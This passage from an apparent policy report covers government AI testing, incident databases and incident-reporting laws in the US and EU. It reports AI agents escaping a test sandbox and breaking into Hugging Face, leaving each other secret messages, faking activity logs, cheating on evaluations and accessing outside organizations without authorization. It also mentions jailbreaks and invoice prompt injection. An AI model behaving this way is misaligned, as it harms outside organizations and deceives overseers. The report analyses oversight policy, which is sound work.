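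The company called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. It still worked with the government on a system to detect and block such attempts, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days. According to *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, a newsletter from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity.

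Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to give the model to a small set of government-approved partners first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began a preview with around 20 organizations on June 26 and released the model to the public on July 9. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, described GPT-5.6 as the first American frontier model to clear a government access process.

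OpenAI complied, but said such a process should not become the long-term default. Anthropic asked for a shared industry framework for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Both complaints are reasonable, because a company can't plan around informal requests the way it can around a strict rule.

An executive order asks companies to share powerful new models with the government before releasing them to the public, and the White House finished an accompanying testing framework by August 1. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. According to the Center for AI Safety, though, companies can volunteer a model for up to 30 days of government review, which concentrates on cyber capabilities. Officials briefed the major AI companies privately on August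 4. By August 12, the White House was planning to extend the framework to open-weight models once they reach the frontier.

### Should the criteria be secret?

Secrecy serves a purpose in this kind of testing. A detailed list of cyber tasks would show hostile governments what American agencies worry about, and developers could train their models on it. Unpublished criteria are also easier to change when a new kind of attack appears. Canada's institute favors as much transparency as possible in evaluation, but would withhold dangerous biological or cyber data and methods for breaking safeguards.

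These are good reasons to hide the test questions, but much weaker reasons to hide the rules. A driving examiner can publish what counts as a failure without publishing the route. Similarly, the White House could state what level of ability leads to a restriction, who decides, how long the decision takes and how a company can appeal. The Kimi K3 assessment named its tests, tasks and limits without giving anyone a working attack. The present secrecy also does little to stop developers from training to the criteria, because the administration briefed them and no one else.

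Hidden rules also make favoritism hard to detect. If the government held back one company's model for a month and approved a similar one from a rival in a week, outsiders could not tell whether the delay was due to the model or to politics. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for the records, amid allegations that the framework could conceal manipulation and corruption. The suit doesn't prove any such abuse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that people should not have to rely on faith in institutions to accept what AI systems produce when they could have evidence they can check.

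Both Democrats and conservatives pressed the administration to publish the document. Senate Democrats wrote to the administration in August, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a request for the document two days later. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records in September, and that they revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement it had made with the group in September. As of December 2026, the public has no official text of the criteria.

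The American center's independence is in doubt as well. It has no permanent leader, and the White House recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Reporting to the White House could help if a test found something urgent. But the center will find it harder to deliver unwelcome results if it answers to the people who decide on releases, and outsiders won't know that it tried to deliver them if it publishes nothing.

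### The international network

Ten institutes compare their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK is coordinating the network in 2026. China isn't a member, although Chinese companies made every model that the American center publicly assessed this year.

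The network has run three joint exercises. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented details when answering from a supplied text. Small differences in method affected the results, as they also do in private laboratories' tests.

In early 2025, Singapore led the second exercise, which examined whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Institutes tested two open-weight models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. So did the reliability of the AI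 judges that graded the answers, measured against human reviewers. A country that relies on English tests, or that translates the tests but not the judge's instructions, could therefore miss a weakness in the model its citizens use.

In the third exercise, from July 2025, the institutes tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. They were mainly trying to work out how to test agents, so the exercise is a poor basis for ranking models or countries. Agents remain a priority for the network after its July 2026 meeting in Seoul.

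Members have different aims for this cooperation. UK AISI emphasizes comparable results and public trust in AI. CAISI (2026) also listed good measurement as an aim, but said it would advocate for American interests in the network, and its mission now includes ensuring US dominance of international standards. Members can still agree on how many times to run a test, but agreeing on which result should keep a model off the market would be much harder, and the network has not attempted it.

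### When companies test each other

Competing AI companies have the skills and computers that many governments lack. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models, looking for invented facts and misalignment, meaning behavior that a model's developers do not want. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that the companies hoped to find problems their own tests had missed.

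OpenAI and Anthropic both found problems in their joint testing. Certain models were too willing to help with misuse or showed sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, according to SQ Magazine. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Each company had chosen a different balance between caution and usefulness, which its own staff could easily overlook because they were used to it.

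The exercise could not change a decision to release the models, because they were already on sale. Each company also depended on the other's goodwill, and Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over breaches of its terms of service. A company that tests a competitor might exaggerate what it finds, or test leniently in the hope of similar treatment.

AI companies returned to the idea of joint testing in September 2026, when they discussed auditing each other, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. A useful arrangement would need to cover unreleased models and give testers the right to publish. Without that right, a tester could find a serious problem and have to keep quiet about it.

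### Would shared government facilities help?

Countries have a strong economic case for sharing tests and results. As a made-up example, suppose a cyber range costs $2 million to build and $20,000 to run on one model. If ten countries each build their own and test the same five models, they spend $21 million. If they share one range and its results, they spend $2.1 million. Most of the saving comes from experts having to build the range only once. Scale AI, a company that sells AI data and testing, proposed a private version with the American institute. Developers would take a test once and could share the result with institutes around the world.

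Funding alone wouldn't provide the staff that testing requires. UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, while ABC News describes the American center as tiny. Staff still have to read what the agents did during tests, because UK AISI found cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. The institute has released software that helps by stopping a test once its results are precise enough. But a country that sends no staff to a shared facility would have to trust conclusions it can't check.

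Secure test environments are also hard to build. In a trial reported in April 2026, an agent inside UK AISI's isolated test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators. A more serious failure followed during a cyber evaluation that began on July 25, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. OpenAI reports that UK AISI identified 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 involving models from another laboratory. By October the institute had changed its security measures and said that work remained.

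A shared facility could pay for better isolation than ten small ones could, but it would put dangerous models and secret tests in one place, where a single break-in could expose them all. Using shared designs for separate computers in several countries would keep most of the savings and reduce that risk.

None of this gives an institute the right to test a model. Governments can gain some leverage as customers. CAISI, for example, has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluations during procurement. This leverage works only on companies that want government contracts. For other companies, a shared laboratory would still depend on voluntary access, and a developer could withhold the model that most needs testing.

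Institutes can test open-weight models without the developer's permission because the weights are public. UK AISI estimates that the best of these models match the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Governments could open a shared testing facility now, starting with these models, and gain practice testing capabilities that closed models reached only recently.

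## Public databases of AI incidents

Public incident databases collect AI failures that testing did not prevent, and anyone can search them. Human editors build the AI Incident Database one entry at a time. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that coordinates policy, instead uses software that sorts news from around the world every day to find incidents.

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018. Aviation and nuclear power kept systematic records of their failures, but AI companies had no such record and repeated each other's mistakes. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which McGregor helped found, now runs the database.

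### From a news story to an incident number

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses the example of an emergency motion containing AI-generated legal errors, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a bankruptcy case. Someone who read about the motion in a newspaper could submit the article to the database by entering its web address, title, author, publication date and full text. The article would then become a "report", which is only evidence that something happened.

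An editor then looks for an existing entry by searching for the firm, the case, the court and distinctive phrases from the article. If the event is already there, the editor attaches the article to that entry instead of creating a new incident, even if the article reports a later lawsuit or apology.

If the event is new, the editor asks five questions:

- Is there a specific event? Here it is the filing of the motion.
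- Can the editor identify an AI system? The exact product may be unknown.
- Did the AI help cause the harm? The editor asks whether the same thing would probably have happened without it.
- Was there harm, or nearly harm? The errors burdened the court and the other parties.
- Does at least one source support the essentials?

If a colleague had caught the errors in a private draft, the event would normally fail the fourth question. The database might then list it as an "issue", its term for a possible harm that has yet to occur or be detected.

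An accepted event gets an incident number, a cautious title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. In the Sullivan & Cromwell case, the date is the day the firm filed the motion, even if the press noticed weeks later. The editor also records who built the system, who used it, whom it harmed and which systems were involved. The editor lists Sullivan & Cromwell as the user and adds the broader label "law firms" so that researchers can find similar cases. The editor names the AI company only if a source does. Editors record allegations without deciding whether they are true.

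The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents, numbered 1471 to 1618, between May and July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). It had added 108 in the three months to January. By September, the newest entry on its home page was number 1697, about a California police officer who used a license-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. The total number of incidents is slightly lower than the latest entry number because editors retire a number when they find a duplicate.

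### How the OECD's software handles the same story

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor takes its news from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes what happens next. If several newspapers covered the bankruptcy motion, the software would do the following:

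1. It retrieves the event because Event Registry has tagged it with an AI-related concept.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that look irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o labels each remaining event an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
3. The models then label each article separately. If most of the articles get a different label from the event, the event takes the articles' label.
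4. Another model reads three articles from different outlets and writes the title and summary. It also fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and how severe it was.
5. The software finds the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The software adds new articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that it is likely to treat any later article as a report of a separate event. If a judge ruled on the motion two months later, an article about the ruling could therefore create a second entry, whereas an editor at the AI Incident Database would add it to the first.

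The OECD's monitor listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards in early October 2026, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. It had listed about 17,048 when its newest item was dated September 16, so it grew by roughly 1,050 in 18 days, or 58 a day. Its methodology page gives lower typical rates, 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. Part of the increase may come from older events, because the OECD has also been relabeling events from before November 2024, when it switched to its present method.

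### The same event under two definitions

The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if it led, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that caused no actual harm can be at most a hazard. The AI Incident Database also counts near harm as an incident, but only if something outside the system prevented the damage.

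| What happened | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a forged invoice | Incident | Incident |
| A bookkeeper happens to stop the payment | Incident | Hazard |
| The agent's own filter stops the payment | Usually not an incident | Possibly a hazard |
| A researcher fools the agent in a laboratory | Issue | Hazard |
| An expert warns that agents could help spies | Issue at most | Hazard |

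The last row resembles a real entry, in which the OECD's software labeled an article about possible AI-assisted espionage and cyberattacks a hazard, although the article reported no harm. The software also classified an account of job losses as an incident while describing the information as "unverified and anonymous". Both choices fit the OECD's definitions, but the figure of 18,100 is therefore not a count of injured people.

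### Classification schemes

In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident, including what happened, where, in which industry and whom it affected. The framework lets countries keep their own laws and still describe incidents in comparable ways. The OECD's incident monitor already uses some of the criteria to organize its entries, and the OECD is developing a form for people to submit incidents directly. It also plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would make the monitor less dependent on the press.

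The main schemes use different criteria. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) proposed classes based on the severity of harm, with separate categories for serious incidents and serious hazards. The Goals-Methods-Failures scheme in the AI Incident Database is more useful to engineers because it records what the system was for, which technique it used and what went wrong technically. For the invoice agent, the goal would be paying bills, the method would be a language model with access to payments, and the failure would be following instructions in a document.

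*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a 2024 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared the leading databases and concluded that their conflicting definitions and categories make comparable research difficult. Language models could help. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a tool that can apply a new classification scheme to old entries, so that researchers can combine records that used different labels. The tool cannot supply facts that the original article left out.

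There is little evidence on how consistently people classify the same incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and two schemes used to classify them. It found ambiguities that better instructions would not remove, because news reports often leave the cause, the technical details or the extent of the harm uncertain. The paper explains why editors might disagree but does not measure how often they do.

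A direct test would be to give two editors the same 100 reports and compare their labels. The raw agreement rate would overstate their consistency because some labels would match by chance. If each editor calls 90% of reports incidents and 10% issues, they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Editors who agreed on 91 reports would have a kappa of (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Until someone publishes such figures for the main schemes, small differences between categories deserve little weight.

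### Why entries can rise while harm falls

The number of entries in an incident database is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that the database records. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harms in one year and a database records 2% of them, which gives 20 entries. If harms fall to 800 the next year but reporters become more interested and the database records 5%, it gains 40 entries, twice as many as the year before.

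The published figures make it hard to tell how common AI incidents are. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported that the OECD's count rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025. Yet the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither figure measures harm per use, which buyers and regulators would most like to know. A chatbot with five times as many entries as its rival but fifty times as many users may well be safer.

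An incident's chance of being recorded also depends on who is involved. Atherton and McGregor expect their database to overrepresent cases from wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news, and to underrepresent those that happen inside private organizations or affect marginalized groups. Editors can also change the pattern. In early 2026, they added several Croatian deepfake cases, including one from 2023 and three from 2024. A chart by entry date would make these look like a surge of harm in 2026, while a chart by event date would undercount recent months until editors add the missing cases.

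Companies see events that the press never hears about. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents with AI agents at OpenAI and other companies. Most were not known to have caused harm, so the AI Incident Database would probably exclude them. But only the companies' own logs show how often an agent misbehaves before someone gets hurt.

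### Estimating what nobody recorded

Comparing two databases gives a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose one has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 60 appear in both. The first database then contains 40% of the incidents in the second. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 200/0.4, or 500. The two databases together contain 290 different incidents, so about 210 are missing from both. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in the next.

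The method assumes that an incident's inclusion in one database does not make it more likely to be included in the other. AI incident databases often violate this assumption because they draw on the same news coverage. If 1,000 incidents occurred but the press could have learned of only 500, the method would give an estimate of 500, because it cannot account for incidents that neither database could have found.

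Failing to match records of the same incident pushes the estimate up instead. If researchers miss 20 of the 60 shared incidents because the databases describe them differently, the measured overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 750. A shared identifier for each incident would prevent this error, but it wouldn't help with incidents the news didn't cover, which are probably the larger problem.

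Coverage of AI incidents can be thin. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of cyberattacks, lists 289 attacks from January 2023 to mid-November 2026 in which someone stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. Only 57 have two or more independent publishers, 201 have one, and 31 come solely from another incident database. Since most of the listed attacks have only one independent publisher, many others probably went unreported. *AI Hacking Incidents* likewise describes its figures as counts of what people noticed and wrote up.

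### McGregor's advice to companies and governments

McGregor hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own incident records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concludes that this hasn't happened and blames liability. A plaintiff who sues over a defective product has to establish a harm, and a company's careful account of what its AI did wrong would help the plaintiff do that. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. McGregor thinks companies will now be even more reluctant to write such accounts.

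He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. For the invoice agent, the engineers might receive the instruction "ask a person before paying a new recipient" instead of a memo about a customer who lost $40,000. This could make the agent safer, but it leaves other companies to discover the same fault themselves, which is the problem McGregor built the database to solve. The customer could also find it harder to prove what went wrong.

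McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, such as an attacker tricking an agent into handing over an account. Governments have collected reports of software vulnerabilities for decades, and companies broadly accept the practice. Product-safety data is more contentious because it can increase a powerful company's liabilities. McGregor is probably right that security incidents are the politically easier place to start. But there may be no attacker when a chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide or a screening tool turns away qualified tenants, so governments that only ever collect security incidents will have poor records of such harms.

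### Open models and agents

Companies also cannot report what they do not see. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York's new reporting law leaves a large gap because it defines which models it covers by the resources used to train them. An agent's risk depends more on what it can do unsupervised, where people use it and which tools it has than on those resources. A less capable model that can transfer money may deserve more attention than a more capable one that only answers questions.

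Open-weight models widen the gap because the developer has no log of what a model does once a user has downloaded it. Matias and Zhang point to a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that changed its strategy from one device to the next. They want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that build agents and those that use them.

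This is a strong argument for databases that accept reports from anyone, since the victim may be the only person with both the evidence and a reason to share it. But victims' reports are harder to use, because a business that loses money to somebody else's agent may not know which model was behind it. Matias and Zhang add that the field lacks standards for reporting and analyzing incidents, so collecting more reports would not automatically make them more reliable.

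### Proposals for a US federal database

Two bills from the summer of 2026 would give NIST a central role. Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer introduced the House's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) on June 18. It concerns flaws, which are weaknesses that could let a system violate a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Ross's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have NIST set up a voluntary national database of flaws or adapt an existing one. For incidents, NIST would only gather experts to consider whether voluntary tracking is useful and worth the cost, and would report to Congress within three years.

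Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would give NIST one year to open a public database of security and safety incidents, with a single identifier for all the reports about one event. Staff would look for causes in the system, its deployment, and its operation or misuse. Reporting would be voluntary. NIST would anonymize those affected unless they agreed to be named, protect submissions from public-records requests, and consult the developer before publishing a safety incident.

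Warner defines a safety incident as an event that materially increases the risk that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment, whether or not the event harms anyone. NIST would have to publish examples of what "materially increases" means, and the size of the database would depend heavily on them.

The idea has had support for several years. Bloomberg Government lists the Future Society, the Center for Data Innovation, the Federation of American Scientists and Stanford HAI among its backers. Robusto argues for it in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. He says existing databases mostly hold incidents the media covered, whereas a law could promise confidentiality and so attract reports that journalists never see. He favors NIST because it is not a regulator and already runs the national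 database of software vulnerabilities. His proposed form would require as little information as possible, which should bring in more reports, but many could lack the detail needed to reveal a cause.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, objects that broad requirements would burden companies and might produce little useful information. He would focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Cost and noise are problems even if reporting is voluntary. The OECD's software examines about 1,000 events a day to find a few dozen incidents at most. If a federal office received 1,000 reports a day and an analyst spent 15 minutes on each, it would need about 31 full-time analysts to read them. A narrow definition would be cheaper, but experts in a 2025 discussion summarized in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*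 warned that narrow definitions leave out near misses and other early signs of trouble.

Thierer also fears that reports would lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replies that reporting reduces this risk, because a company that took part and learned from others' incidents can show that it acted reasonably. Taking part would help a company that fixed the problem but hurt one that read about the hidden-text trick in March, did nothing, and paid a forged invoice in June. Warner's bill protects what companies submit to NIST but does not clearly protect their internal records, which McGregor expects plaintiffs to seek.

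Jeanmarie would require reports of the most serious events, such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, and keep reporting of near misses and minor failures voluntary. Neither bill includes such a requirement, which makes both easier to pass, but a company could stay silent about a serious and embarrassing failure.

### Has a database changed anything?

McGregor credits the AI Incident Database with helping to lay the foundations for the OECD's reporting framework, which prompted work on incident standards at the standards bodies ISO and ETSI. *The Guardian* relied on the database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an industrial scale. McGregor believes the database has helped thousands of researchers and engineers build safer systems, but he doesn't name a product that a company changed because of an entry.

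The database records what companies and regulators did after an incident, such as recalls, fines and corrected filings. These records show that people respond to incidents, but they don't show that the database influences those responses. A carmaker that recalls its software after a crash, for example, would probably have done so even if the crash had never been added to the database.

Better evidence would be an engineering record that cites a database entry as the reason for a change, followed by a measured drop in the failure it describes. Another example would be a developer using a test set built from past entries to find a fault that its own tests had missed. Public examples of either are hard to find. A federal office could collect them by asking companies each year what they had changed after reading its reports, but neither bill requires NIST to ask.

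## Laws that require developers to report incidents

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain serious incidents to a government office, even if no journalist or customer has noticed them. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, and the EU's AI Act already applies to general-purpose models. The two federal database bills from the summer of 2026 would not require anyone to report an incident.

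### The parts of a reporting duty

Lawmakers who write a reporting duty have to decide who must report, which events count, how quickly the report is due, who receives it, what the public gets to see and what the penalty is for failing to report. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) was the first to set these terms, and New York and Illinois copied most of its wording. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both allow much less time to report.

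The EU's AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets the deadline in days. A developer that hasn't signed must still report serious incidents, but has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
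|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Trigger | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Same four | Same four | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches |
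| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
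| Official summary | Yearly, anonymized, from January 1, 2027 | Yearly, anonymized, from January 1, 2028 | Yearly, anonymized, first due by January 1, 2029 | No routine public summary |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other kinds of serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The deadline may be shorter for a breach than for a death because a breach could still be spreading while the developer writes its report. The code also calls for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the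 incident.

The fines differ even more than the deadlines. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum would be $600 million, while California's would be $1 million, or about 26 minutes of revenue. The state fines also apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as in the other two states, smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but can't be fined for failing to do so. For large companies, the threat of a public lawsuit by the attorney general is probably a stronger reason to comply than the fine.

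### Four triggers in state law

A developer in any of the three states must report:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

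"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as theft.

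An invoice agent that sends $40,000 to a fraudster falls far short of these triggers. A foreign government's theft of a frontier model's weights doesn't meet them either, unless someone is hurt as a result. The part of SB 53 that protects employees who report concerns defines a critical safety incident more broadly, and there property damage is enough. A theft could therefore count as a critical safety incident under that part of the law without the company having to report it.

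A California State Assembly analysis of the bill described the reporting system as a way to track "severe or high-risk events" promptly. But high risk alone rarely requires a report, because only the deception trigger applies without any harm. That trigger excludes behavior during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a laboratory does not have to report deception that it deliberately provoked in a test.

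### California and the Hugging Face intrusion

The first prominent case came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an internal hacking test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

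Under three of the four triggers, that answer is easy to defend, because nobody had reported a death or an injury and there was no sign of $1 billion in damage. It is harder to defend under the deception trigger, which requires no injury and exempts only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore goes too far when it describes the law as covering only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

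In late August, after Snow had given his answer, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the intrusion. According to Mission Local, it found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like using deception to get around monitoring. The remaining question would be whether it showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, a phrase SB 53 does not define and the company has to interpret first.

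A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the state never meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is fair, since the law is about catastrophes. But an incident in which an AI system breaks out of its test environment and into another company could give a government warning of a catastrophe, and the state had no right to be told about this one. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the intrusion would have been reportable under SB 1047, his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but after the intrusion they called for a stronger SB 53.

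Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If the emergency office receives no reports, that could mean either that no reportable incident has happened or that companies have failed to report one, and the office has no easy way to tell which. SB 53 requires the office to review the reports it receives but gives it no power to look for missing ones.

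### What the EU learned, and whether it had to be told

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the intrusion, but lawyers and consultants disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) is less sure that this incident was reportable.

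The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released carried out the intrusion. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger case for not reporting it. The American state laws avoid this problem because they apply once a developer begins training a frontier model, and their report forms include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. California's law clearly covers unreleased models but usually requires an injury. The EU's law requires less harm but may not cover unreleased models, which are the most likely to cause surprises.

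A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no official report on a separate incident known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident anyway and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

The EU can also request information from developers without waiting for an incident report. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the first prominent use of that power. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews article, the AI Office sent requests to both companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests concerned the Hugging Face intrusion and an Anthropic model's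 unauthorized access to three outside organizations, and covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The office has had enforcement powers under the Act only since August 2026. The power to request information makes an unclear reporting trigger less damaging, because a regulator that reads about an incident in the news can demand the details, but it helps little with incidents the regulator hasn't heard of.

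### The federal position

The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behavior. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the older rules that may apply instead. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that hides known weaknesses while advertising its product as safe.

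These rules protect investors, people whose data leaks, and consumers. A company that sees alarming behavior in a test may not have to disclose it to anyone if no data leaks and its finances are unaffected. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill in Congress that would require reports of dangerous behavior such as attempts to evade human oversight, which its sponsor called a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Another Senate proposal would require companies to take reasonable precautions against harm and let the Secretary of Commerce seek evidence that they had done so. That would help investigators ask about precautions, but it would not by itself require companies to report incidents.

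The White House moved faster than Congress. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by its models, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that at its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a way for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the federal government. The demand for disclosure has political force, particularly because the government had restricted access to two companies' models that summer. But it sets no reporting threshold, form or fine, and developers will find it hard to disclose incidents "immediately" without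 knowing what counts as one.

The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on handling incidents that occur while developers train and test advanced agents. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and thereby breaches the limits or safeguards its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. In a cybersecurity incident, the target is a computer system or information. A single event can be both kinds of incident.

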